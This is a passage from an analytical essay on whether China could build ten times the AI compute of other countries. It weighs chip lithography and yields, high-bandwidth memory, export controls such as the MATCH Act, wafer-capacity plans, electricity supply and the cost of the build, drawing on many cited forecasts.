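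Chinese factories therefore print their finest layers with DUV machines in several passes, a method called multi-patterning. CSIS compares it to building up a detailed image by overlaying several coarser stencils. In one version, the factory exposes the same layer up to four times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. The passes must align to within hundredths of the width of a human hair, according to Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024). An analyst quoted there said the method uses more resources than EUV and is prone to misalignment and lost chips.

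Another version, self-aligned quadruple patterning, needs fewer exposures. The factory prints a set of lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the originals, leaving two lines of film for each printed line. Repeating the process gives four. Huawei has filed patents on the technique, but Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) says it is unclear whether such an unusual approach can reach the cutting edge.

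Both versions add steps, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers a month. Each added step can also ruin dies. If a process had 30 extra steps and each spoiled 1% of the dies, the factory would lose 26% of them. Actual yields are consistent with a large penalty, although inexperience and weaker tools also contribute. Blablová and Rahman put yields at the 7-nanometre class at 90% for TSMC and under 50% for SMIC. Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimate for SMIC was about 30%, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*, a Vietnamese report on China's expansion plans.

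SMIC's circuits are also less dense than TSMC's. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million. If half of SMIC's dies work and 90% of TSMC's do, a SMIC wafer has 28% as many working transistors as a TSMC wafer.

Epoch AI expects the density gap to last. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser, while TSMC plans a 1.6-nanometre process for 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre one for 2029. SMIC could push DUV further, but only with more passes, lower throughput and higher costs. TechInsights' *Huawei announces 5nm* is more optimistic. In its extrapolation, Huawei gains a quarter of a year on the West with each new process and catches up by 2031. But it assumes one new process every seven quarters, which leaves time for only three or four by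 then. Those would gain Huawei about a year in total, so it would catch up only if it started no more than about a year behind.

### Stacking circuits instead of shrinking them

Huawei's long-term answer is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which bonds one layer of circuits on top of another. This shortens the wiring and fits more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports that its first phone chip made this way, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, draws 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher clock speed. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, is sceptical of that date in The Daily Upside's *Huawei’s Chip Plans*. The article also notes that stacked chips run hotter.

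Extending folding from phone chips to AI chips will be hard. Heat is a much bigger problem in a chip that draws hundreds of watts than in one that draws ten. Folding also lowers yield, because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's phone-chip example, 70% of dies work, so about half of two-die stacks would. For dies of 800 square millimetres with the same density of defects, only about 1% of stacks would work. Factories can avoid some of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, and Huawei could fold smaller dies, but its roadmap has no folded Ascend before 2030.

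Folding would do less for China's total compute than for the speed of each chip. A two-layer chip takes about twice as much silicon as a single-layer one of the same footprint, so folding does not get more transistors out of a wafer. Lower power and faster clocks would help, but they would not relieve a shortage of wafers.

### China's own EUV machines

Chinese EUV machines would address the problem directly, and forecasts of their arrival range from 2027 to the 2070s. CSIS relays claims that Huawei had a prototype under test and wanted to use it to make 5-nanometre chips by 2026 and reach volume production by 2027. Like ASML's machines, the prototype produces light by striking droplets of tin with a laser. Huawei is also reportedly exploring a light source based on electron beams, which could be more efficient but needs several separate breakthroughs.

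The 2026 part of this plan seems to have slipped, since SMIC still makes Huawei's latest Ascend chips on DUV lines. Epoch AI expects usable Chinese machines only after 2030. UDN reports that analysts cited by the Wall Street Journal think China will need at least ten years to catch up with today's EUV technology, and the most pessimistic say 50. Even ten years would take up the whole period in which China is supposed to gain its tenfold lead.

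These forecasts partly measure different things. A prototype that prints a test pattern could exist years before a machine that runs reliably in a factory, and a factory needs many machines. Increasing production can be slow even for ASML. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that customers want more than the roughly 100 EUV machines the industry is on course for in 2030, but suppliers such as the mirror maker Carl Zeiss take years to expand. A Chinese manufacturer would have to create this supply chain as well as the machine.

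China could surprise outside observers again. Few of them expected SMIC to reach 7 nanometres in 2022, and CSIS warns that the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance one or two years late. But even if China secretly had a working machine by the end of 2026, building a large fleet before the early 2030s would be a remarkable achievement.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. The manufacturer etches narrow holes into the memory wafers and fills them with copper, which carries signals between layers. It then grinds the wafers down to tens of micrometres, cuts them into dies and stacks the dies. A packaging company places the stacks next to the processor on a thin base covered in fine wiring.

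An HBM stack fails if any one of its layers is defective or badly bonded. If each layer had a 95% chance of being sound and properly bonded, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work and 54% of twelve-layer ones. A DRAM maker therefore can't become a large HBM supplier just by reassigning wafers.

China's main hope in memory is CXMT, which MERICS, a German think tank on China, ranks as the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker by capacity. China's share of the world memory market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, mostly because of CXMT. The company has three large factories in Beijing and Hefei and plans new ones in Shanghai with two to three times the capacity of its Hefei site. But it has mainly made older kinds of memory, and Epoch AI puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) two generations behind the frontier.

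China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing from almost nothing. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI, CXMT's HBM wafer starts would rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers. CXMT's growth, together with better yields, would reduce that to 11 times in 2028.

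The processors would then become the bigger problem. In 2026 Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to rise to 9 in 2028. That is why Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone reaches only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre, those chips would draw 2 to 4 gigawatts. Patel expects 5 to 10 gigawatts of domestic chips that year, so he must be counting on more memory, more output from Huawei's rivals or more chips that don't need HBM.

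American rules of December 2024 bar foreign companies from selling HBM to China. Smuggling could fill part of the gap but is unlikely to fill it all. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, it would make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia. The smuggled HBM would be worth over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

The controls on tools for stacking memory are looser. They cover copper-filling machines and the hole-etching machines made by the American company Lam Research, but not the etching machines made by Tokyo Electron. Grinders face few restrictions, and cutting and temporary bonding machines face none. CXMT can therefore probably keep expanding its stacking lines, as long as it can equip the factories that make the DRAM.

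Huawei can also work around the HBM shortage by designing chips that use slower memory, as it did with the 950PR. Its roadmap to 2029 includes no more AI chips of this kind, but that could change, and such chips would be more useful if AI models were made less dependent on memory bandwidth. Methods for doing that would also help Nvidia, which is short of HBM too.

Some reports name SMIC rather than memory as the main constraint. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate problem than chip design. But The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that SMIC would stop being Huawei's main bottleneck by the end of 2025. According to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, Chinese authorities help decide which designers get advanced capacity, and Huawei comes first. Both accounts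 can therefore be right, since Huawei can run out of memory while its smaller rivals are still waiting for wafers.

### Foreign machines and Chinese replacements

Besides lithography machines, chip factories need machines to deposit thin films, etch patterns, clean wafers and measure the results. The leading suppliers of chipmaking equipment are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), Japanese (Tokyo Electron) and Dutch (ASML). A production line needs all of these machines in the right proportions, so one missing tool can hold up production.

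SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early but might not be able to use them in 2026 because it lacked the supporting equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. SMIC still expected to add about 40,000 wafers a month of capacity that year, though not necessarily for advanced chips.

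Chinese toolmakers are improving, and JHICC, a memory company on the American blacklist, now lets them test their machines on a working production line. Mark Li, a chip analyst at Bernstein, told Nikkei Asia that they had made real progress in everything except lithography, particularly EUV. According to the same account, foreign machines still far outperform local ones, and an executive at one of SMIC's foreign suppliers doubted that Chinese factories could expand very quickly under the present restrictions.

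China lags in lithography, even in DUV. The Chinese company SMEE has its own scanner, but nobody has confirmed that any factory uses it in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines rely on immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV equipment, from ASML and the Japanese company Nikon. China would therefore need its own immersion machines to expand advanced production without foreign suppliers.

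China's chipmaking effort is split between Huawei, with its thousands of affiliated companies, and the country's traditional toolmaking industry. The two compete for funding and influence but complement each other, according to the journal American Affairs. Huawei has set up a toolmaker called SiCarrier and is building its own chip factories. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the factories might rival SMIC's capacity within a year, but in early 2026 Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7-nanometre chips.

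China is better placed in packaging, which LogicFolding depends on. Export controls mostly don't cover the machines that bond layers together. Epoch AI reports that Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented a bonding machine in March 2026. These machines will help China combine the dies it has, but they won't increase the number it can make.

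### The MATCH Act

Machines already in China need spare parts and regular maintenance, and the United States and its allies have different rules on providing them. American toolmakers may not service machines in China's advanced factories. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even when the machines are ones they could no longer sell there.

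The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close that gap. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It also names five companies (SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC) and would normally deny them new tools, spare parts, servicing and technical support for all their factories. An amendment has since removed the original bill's ban on special low-temperature etching machines.

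The present rules focus on individual factories. Supporters of the bill say this lets a company buy machines for an older plant and then move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The bill would instead cover whole companies. It would also give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology.

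Analysts at Bernstein think the MATCH bill could freeze China's advanced chipmaking capacity at its present level and make existing machines almost impossible to maintain, according to the Greek report *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς* (Liberal.gr). That seems right for the first few years. Over a decade, though, the bill would also give Chinese factories a strong reason to buy from domestic toolmakers, and the freeze would be permanent only if those toolmakers failed.

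The MATCH Act has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but its path from there is uncertain. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. This would reduce China's chip imports, but only controls on chipmaking tools would limit what its own factories can make. Patel named the MATCH Act as one of the main uncertainties in his forecast for China after 2028.

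### Software and useful compute

Software affects how much work Chinese chips do, but not how many China makes. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, came out more than a decade before Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN poorly documented and run into frequent crashes. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to help them move their code from CUDA.

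Inefficient software can waste much of a chip's computing power. Epoch AI cites a test in which two programs for running AI models got 1,920 and 9,228 words or word fragments a second per chip from the same Nvidia hardware. Software matters even more on Huawei's systems because they make up for weaker chips by spreading each task over more of them. If the software doesn't keep closely related work on neighbouring chips, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

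To adapt, ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, which is harder to move. Chinese companies have strong reasons to improve Huawei's CANN software as Nvidia chips become scarcer, and Huawei has published much of CANN's code so that others can fix it. The Ascend 950 also supports a programming model that CUDA uses, which should make switching easier. Software looks like the limit most likely to ease within a few years, since China can improve it without foreign machines.

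### The plan for 500,000 wafers a month

Chinese chipmakers plan to raise advanced capacity from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to UDN, which cites the Wall Street Journal. This requires growth of about 75% a year for five years. Nikkei Asia reports plans to go from under 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to 100,000 within one or two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030, though only one of its two sources mentioned the 2030 target.

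Estimates of China's current capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis gives higher figures than either news report. The Swiss bank UBS estimates current capacity at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers, but that includes processes as coarse as 28 nanometres, so advanced capacity must be smaller. DonanımHaber's *Çin, iki yıl içerisinde gelişmiş çip üretimini 5 kat arttırabilir*, a Turkish account of the same plans, adds UBS's later figures.

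| Source | Wafers a month, 2025 or early 2026 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, via UDN | 30,000 | over 500,000 by 2030 (plan) |
| Nikkei Asia | under 20,000 | 100,000 in one to two years, 500,000 more by 2030 (plan) |
| SemiAnalysis, SMIC only | 45,000 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 (estimate) |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware and DonanımHaber | 30,000–50,000, including coarser processes | 50,000–60,000 in 2026 (estimate), 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 (target) |

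SemiAnalysis's figures, which it calls conservative, imply growth of about a third a year. If SMIC kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 190,000 wafers a month in 2030. Huawei's own factories would have to supply most of the remaining 310,000, and they had barely begun advanced production in early 2026.

China's plan for 500,000 advanced wafers a month comes to 6 million a year. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, 6,000 from its 5-nanometre lines and 170,000 memory wafers, according to figures that Patel gave in an earlier interview and the host repeated on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If each Chinese wafer were as good as a TSMC 3-nanometre wafer, the plan would supply enough for 109 gigawatts, ignoring the small 5-nanometre share. Patel expects the whole world to add less than that in 2029.

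Chinese wafers will not be that good, and many will go into phones and other products. The next table therefore discounts for density, then yield, then the share of wafers that goes to AI. The density discount uses SMIC's coming N+4 process, and the yield discount assumes 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC. The AI share starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei's Ascend chips need at most a third of SMIC's advanced wafers in 2026. Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, so all AI chips together would need about 42%.

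| Discount | Factor | Gigawatts of Rubin systems a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 109 |
| Density: 137 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million | 0.61 | 67 |
| Yield: 50%, against 90% | 0.56 | 37 |
| Share of wafers used for AI chips | 0.42 | 15 |

The plan would therefore produce about a seventh of what the raw wafer count suggests. At Morgan Stanley's 30% yield, it would produce 9 gigawatts instead of 15. The AI share is the easiest of the three factors for Beijing to change. If every advanced wafer went to AI chips, the total would be 37 gigawatts, but China's phone makers would have to buy all their advanced processors abroad. Some already do, which has eased the pressure on SMIC.

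Even 15 gigawatts may be too high, because the table assumes that a Chinese transistor does as much work as one of Nvidia's. In 4-bit arithmetic, a Rubin chip is 17.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950. If Rubin's two main dies are about as large as a lithography machine can print, as Blackwell's are, Rubin has roughly twice the silicon at twice the density, and so about four times as many transistors. The remaining factor of about four comes from design and clock speed, and applying it would cut 15 gigawatts to about 4. Huawei could recover some of this with better designs, and the difference is smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth.

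Under the wafer formula for Huawei's chips, AI's share of the planned wafers would make about 50 million Ascend 950s a year at a yield of 35%, or 25 million H100-equivalents. That would be more than 20 times the roughly 1.1 million that China makes in 2026, and slightly more than Nvidia makes this year. But in the gigawatt example, China adds about 30 million as early as 2029, partly with foreign chips.

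### Whether there would be enough memory

The plan for logic wafers also requires enough memory to go with them. At Patel's ratio, 109 gigawatts of Rubin systems would take 1.5 million memory wafers a month. Some analysts expect China's total DRAM capacity to reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, which would not be enough even if every line making phone and computer memory switched to AI.

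Chinese chips use memory less efficiently than Rubin does. At Rubin's efficiency, the discounted 15 gigawatts would take about 220,000 memory wafers a month. At Epoch AI's ratio for 2026, it would take 2.7 times as many, or 590,000, and at its ratio for 2028 it would take 2 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, the whole country produces 600,000 wafers a month for HBM. Memory could therefore hold China below 15 gigawatts even if its logic factories met their target and achieved average yields.

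Epoch AI derives 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents for Huawei from that optimistic case. The wafer formula gives 25 million for all Chinese companies, which is the same order of magnitude. The two calculations start from different ends of the supply chain, but both assume very rapid expansion.

### What the plan would mean for a tenfold lead

Capacity that opens at the end of 2030 would produce few finished chips before mid-2031, because an Ascend chip takes about five months to make by Epoch AI's estimate and eight by JP Morgan's. Even if all 15 gigawatts counted towards 2031, under a construction freeze that began at the end of 2026, China's output would then have to grow by about 85% a year until 2036 to reach ten times the compute of the rest of the world. That is faster than the plan's 75% a year, and the growth would start from a base more than 16 times as large. If all advanced wafers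 went to AI chips, growth of about 45% a year would be enough.

In 2036, the last year of the freeze example, China would need 1 million wafers a month of TSMC's present 3-nanometre quality to add 219 gigawatts. With the three discounts in the table, it would need about 7 million, 14 times the target for 2030. Chinese EUV machines in the early 2030s could greatly reduce that number by improving both density and yield, so when they arrive matters more to the tenfold claim than to any forecast for 2030.

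If the MATCH Act instead succeeded in freezing capacity at 60,000 wafers a month, the same discounts would leave about 2 gigawatts of AI chips a year. China could raise that figure by using more of the wafers for AI chips and improving its yields, but it could not come close to a tenfold lead without replacing foreign machines.

### When the shortage might end

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones and that their hardware and software are fine, UDN reports. He thinks the only problem is that factories cannot make enough of them. He expects this shortage to remain the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 and to ease considerably in about five years.

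Liang has bought and used these chips, but he was speaking to investors whose money he wanted to keep. His view of the software is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips. His capacity forecast is more plausible, because even SemiAnalysis's conservative growth rate would roughly triple SMIC's advanced output by 2030, and CXMT's HBM output is growing faster than that.

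Others think the lack of EUV will hold China back well into the 2030s. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, and the analysts cited by the Wall Street Journal think Chinese EUV is at least ten years away. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035. If that is right, China's factories will still fall well short of domestic demand a year before they are supposed to have given the country 91% of the world's AI compute.

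These views conflict less than they seem to, because Liang is talking about a shortage relative to what Chinese companies want to buy. That shortage could ease while China remained far behind in total compute, since DUV factories can make many mediocre chips at high cost. His forecast doesn't imply parity, let alone a tenfold lead.

Liang would be wrong if Chinese AI companies were still rationing chips in 2031. Earlier signs of trouble would be advanced capacity well short of 150,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, or CXMT making fewer than 100,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2028. Continued large-scale smuggling of HBM after that would also suggest that domestic supply had not caught up. A fall in orders for Nvidia chips would be weak evidence that it had, because Beijing can tell companies not to buy them.

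The pessimists about EUV would be proved wrong if engineers took apart a mass-produced Chinese chip before the early 2030s and found layers printed with EUV, or a single layer of transistors much denser than the 137 million per square millimetre expected of N+4. A prototype or a single demonstration chip would not be enough. The pessimists would also have greatly overestimated how much the lack of EUV limits China's volume if Chinese factories reached 500,000 wafers a month with DUV alone and yields close to TSMC's. To do that without foreign suppliers, China would first need a DUV scanner of its own that works in mass production, which no Chinese scanner is yet known to do.

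## Electricity, money and earlier Chinese industrial expansions

In his forecast, Musk assumes that China will solve its chip shortage and that electricity supply will then determine who has the most AI compute. China has enough electricity to run far more chips than it can make today. But a tenfold lead would require more power than would be available for AI under even the highest projections, and the chips would cost far more than the power stations.

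### The argument from electricity

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that everywhere except in China, companies might within the year be making more chips than they could switch on (Bloomberg, *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key*, 2026). *中国要赢AI竞赛靠电力优势* (2026), a news report from Hong Kong's Sing Tao Headline, says he also argues that improvements in the best chips bring diminishing returns, so China could catch up without the most advanced designs. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap" with China, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power is now scarcer than chips.

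China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Bloomberg cites a projection by the research firm BloombergNEF that China will add over 3,400 more in five years, almost six times as much as the United States. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that the United States added 53 gigawatts in 2025, of which 15 were batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Developers planned to add 86 gigawatts in 2026, including 24 of batteries.

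The gap in electricity generation is smaller. Yew and Wen report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. According to investingLive, Musk expected China to generate about three times as much as the United States in 2026.

American data centres have trouble getting power. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that they will be 44 gigawatts short between 2025 and 2028. Some utilities tell developers to wait years for a connection. A consultant told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre in China is "a non-issue".

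Chips, rather than electricity, constrained China's AI growth from 2022 to 2026. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51, according to figures in Ma's *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. In 2025 China added ten times as much as the United States. Yet by Patel's count, China's share of the world's new AI capacity fell from about a third in 2022 to under a tenth in 2026.

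Musk could still be right about the future if America runs out of power just as China's chip output takes off. That would do more to help China catch up than to help it reach ten times the compute of the rest of the world. Even if the rest of the world built only half as much from 2029 as the gigawatt example assumes, China's lead in 2036 would be 1.5 to one. American companies can also build data centers in countries with spare power.

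### From rated capacity to usable power

A power station's rated capacity is the most it can produce at one moment. AI chips run day and night, so what matters for them is average output:

average power = rated capacity × hours of full output a year / 8,760

Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). The official targets for 2030 imply that wind and solar output will stay low relative to capacity. Xinhua's *China unveils five-year plan for renewable energy development* (2026) lists targets of 2,800 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, producing 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year. That is equivalent to running at full output for about 1,430 hours a year, or 16% of the time. China's other power stations, mostly coal,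 averaged about 4,050 hours in 2025, or 46%.

Wind and solar made up 434 of the 543 gigawatts of capacity that China added in 2025, according to PVTIME's *China's PV, Wind Additions Hit New Highs in 2025* (2026). At these rates, the new capacity can deliver about 120 gigawatts on average.

Actual generation rose by even less, 488 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average of 56 gigawatts. Zhitongcaijing's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026) gives this figure, reproducing the Chinese power industry's annual report. Some of the new plants only started late in the year, and existing plants ran for fewer hours. This partly supports Musk's argument, because it means China has spare capacity. An energy economist quoted in Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026) also cited the low running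 hours as evidence of spare capacity. China's record peak load, in July 2026, was 1,551 gigawatts, but comparing that with the 4,040 gigawatts installed exaggerates the spare capacity, because 1,270 of those gigawatts are solar and produce nothing after dark.

BloombergNEF's projection also looks high so far. It requires China to add 680 gigawatts a year, while the government's five-year plan aims for 1,500 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030, or 300 a year. Installed capacity had reached 4,160 gigawatts by the end of October 2026, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). That is only about 270 more than at the start of the year. Solar slowed the most. China added 124 gigawatts of it in the first ten months, half as much as in the same months of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).

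The official plan may be too low, however. China reached its earlier 2030 target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar six years early (Carbon Brief, *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?*, 2026). The true figure probably lies between the plan and BloombergNEF's projection.

### What other users leave for AI

Most of the new electricity will go to factories, electric cars and households. An official at the National Energy Administration expects China's total consumption to grow by about 600 billion kilowatt-hours a year until 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告* (2026), a Hong Kong account of the same agency's forecasts, says data centres of all kinds will use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 170 billion in 2025. Data centres would then account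 for about a fifth of the growth in consumption over those five years.

Forecasts of data-centre demand have risen quickly. BloombergNEF forecast that data centres would use 2% of China's electricity in 2030, and Bernstein forecast 3%. The newer official forecast is 6%. Wilson (2026) reports almost the same figure from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in *China's data centres to consume more power than South Korea by 2030*. Wood Mackenzie does not expect the share to reach 17% until 2060.

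China's chips are less efficient, so they need more of this power for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72, according to the analysis that Ma translated. At that ratio, a gigawatt in China supports 0.43 times as much computing as a gigawatt in the United States, close to Patel's figure of 0.4.

In the gigawatt example, China's AI chips would draw about 1,800 gigawatts in 2036 if the rest of the world stopped adding AI compute. Running them all year would take 1.5 times as much electricity as China generated in 2025. If the rest of the world kept adding compute, a tenfold lead would take about 19,000 gigawatts, which running year-round is about five times the electricity the world generates now.

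The next table estimates how much power China could give AI by the end of 2036. The first row extends the official forecast for data centres at the same yearly increase. The other rows assume that each pace of construction continues for ten years, that other users' demand grows as officially forecast, and that all the remaining power goes to AI chips, with none used for cooling. The ratios use Patel's factor of 0.4.

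| Assumption | Power for AI (GW) | Ratio under a freeze | Ratio if the others add 75 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre demand grows as officially forecast | 140 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 300 GW of capacity a year (five-year plan) | 250 | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| 543 GW a year (as in 2025) | 670 | 3.7 | 0.35 |
| 680 GW a year (BloombergNEF) | 980 | 5.4 | 0.5 |

The first two rows seem the most realistic. In them, China ends up with roughly as much AI compute as the rest of the world, assuming the rest of the world stops adding any. Even in the last row, China has only about half of what it needs for a tenfold lead.

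Better Chinese chips would change the result under a freeze. If China got as much compute from each gigawatt as the United States does in that case, it would need 720 gigawatts instead of 1,800. Construction at the 2025 pace would then almost be enough, and BloombergNEF's pace would be more than enough. So electricity does not rule out a tenfold lead over rivals that stop building. If they keep building, no row comes close to a tenfold lead, whatever the quality of China's chips.

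Until about 2030, China will probably have enough power for all the chips it can get. Goldman Sachs expects it to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by then, and in the gigawatt example its AI chips draw 150 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Goldman also says that 400 gigawatts is more than three times the expected demand of all the world's data centres, which implies worldwide demand of at most about 130 gigawatts in 2030. That now looks too low, because Patel expects AI alone to pass 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

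Some of China's power is also far from where it is needed. The best wind and solar sites are in the west, while most factories and data-centre customers are in the east. Reuters reports that grid operators turned away 6.6% of the country's solar output in the first half of 2025, and about a third of Tibet's. The capacity of lines carrying power from west to east is due to grow from 340 gigawatts to over 420 by 2030. That will help, but data centres will have to share the extra capacity of about 80 gigawatts with all other users.

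### What the build would cost

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute. At the subsidised rate of 5.6 American cents a kilowatt-hour that Ma gives for some Chinese data centres, running a gigawatt for a year costs about $490 million. The servers and networking for that gigawatt cost $40 to 50 billion, according to Patel, excluding the building and the power station. American industry pays 9.1 cents, so the subsidised rate saves about $300 million a year per gigawatt, under 1% of the price of the hardware. Even with this saving, the electricity for each calculation costs about 1.4 times as much in China as in America, because Chinese chips are less efficient.

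China's expansion of power generation looks cheap compared with the chips. The country's major power companies invested an average of 932 billion yuan (about $133 billion) a year in generation from 2021 to 2025. At Patel's price, one year of that investment would buy the hardware for three gigawatts of AI capacity.

If a Chinese gigawatt costs as much as an American one, the 1,800 gigawatts China would need for a tenfold lead in the freeze case would cost about $80 trillion. If it costs only 0.4 times as much, in proportion to the computing it does, the total would be about $32 trillion. The second assumption is generous to China, because Nvidia's chips seem to do more arithmetic per dollar than Huawei's. *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026) puts China's 2025 GDP at 140 trillion yuan, or about $20 trillion, so the build would cost between 1.6 and 4 times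 the country's annual output.

Most of the bill comes at the end, because the example has China installing over half of its chips in the last two years.

| | Lower price | American price |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips installed in 2036, under a freeze | $10 trillion | $25 trillion |
| Share of China's GDP that year, if it grows 5% a year | 29% | 72% |
| The same share without a freeze | over 500% | over 1,300% |

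China's total investment, including housing and railways, has recently been around 40% of GDP. Even at the lower price, the compute would therefore take up most of the country's investment in 2036. Without a freeze, China could not afford it at today's prices.

Computing may become much cheaper over ten years. If its price fell to a tenth of today's, the chips for 2036 would cost 3 to 7% of GDP in the freeze case. That is more than the 2% of American output that the biggest US technology companies are spending on compute clusters in 2026, but a determined government could manage it. Lower prices help China reach ten times the compute of the rest of the world only if the freeze limits computing speed and not just gigawatts.

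### What China spends now

China is spending much less than the United States. Reuters reports that Bernstein forecast Chinese companies would invest $147 billion in AI in 2027, less than analysts expected Amazon alone to invest that year. America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If Bernstein's forecast is right and Chinese spending is still rising, Chinese companies are spending less than 22% of that amount this year. The forecast may be too low, because Bernstein made it before much of the rise in expected data-centre demand.

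If China spent 2% of its GDP, the same share as the American companies, its $400 billion a year would buy about nine gigawatts at American prices or 22 at the lower price. In the gigawatt example, China adds 50 gigawatts in 2029, which would cost $0.9 trillion to $2.3 trillion, or about 4 to 9% of its GDP that year.

American AI companies are also better able to pay for compute from their revenue. Patel says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt of compute, which costs it $10 to 15 million, and that it made its first profit in the second quarter of 2026. The Chinese AI company Zhipu lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, over 12 times its revenue, and its rivals are in a price war. If Chinese AI companies can't earn enough to pay for more chips, the state would have to cover much of the difference.

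The Chinese state already supports chipmaking heavily. Patel claims that China's chip industry gets significantly more in subsidies than the chip industries of all other countries combined, but he gives no source. The best-known funds are not enough to confirm or refute this claim. China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in its third round in 2024, while the American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing grants. Chinese companies also get cheap loans, tax breaks and local government money, which are hard to add up, so Patel may well be right.

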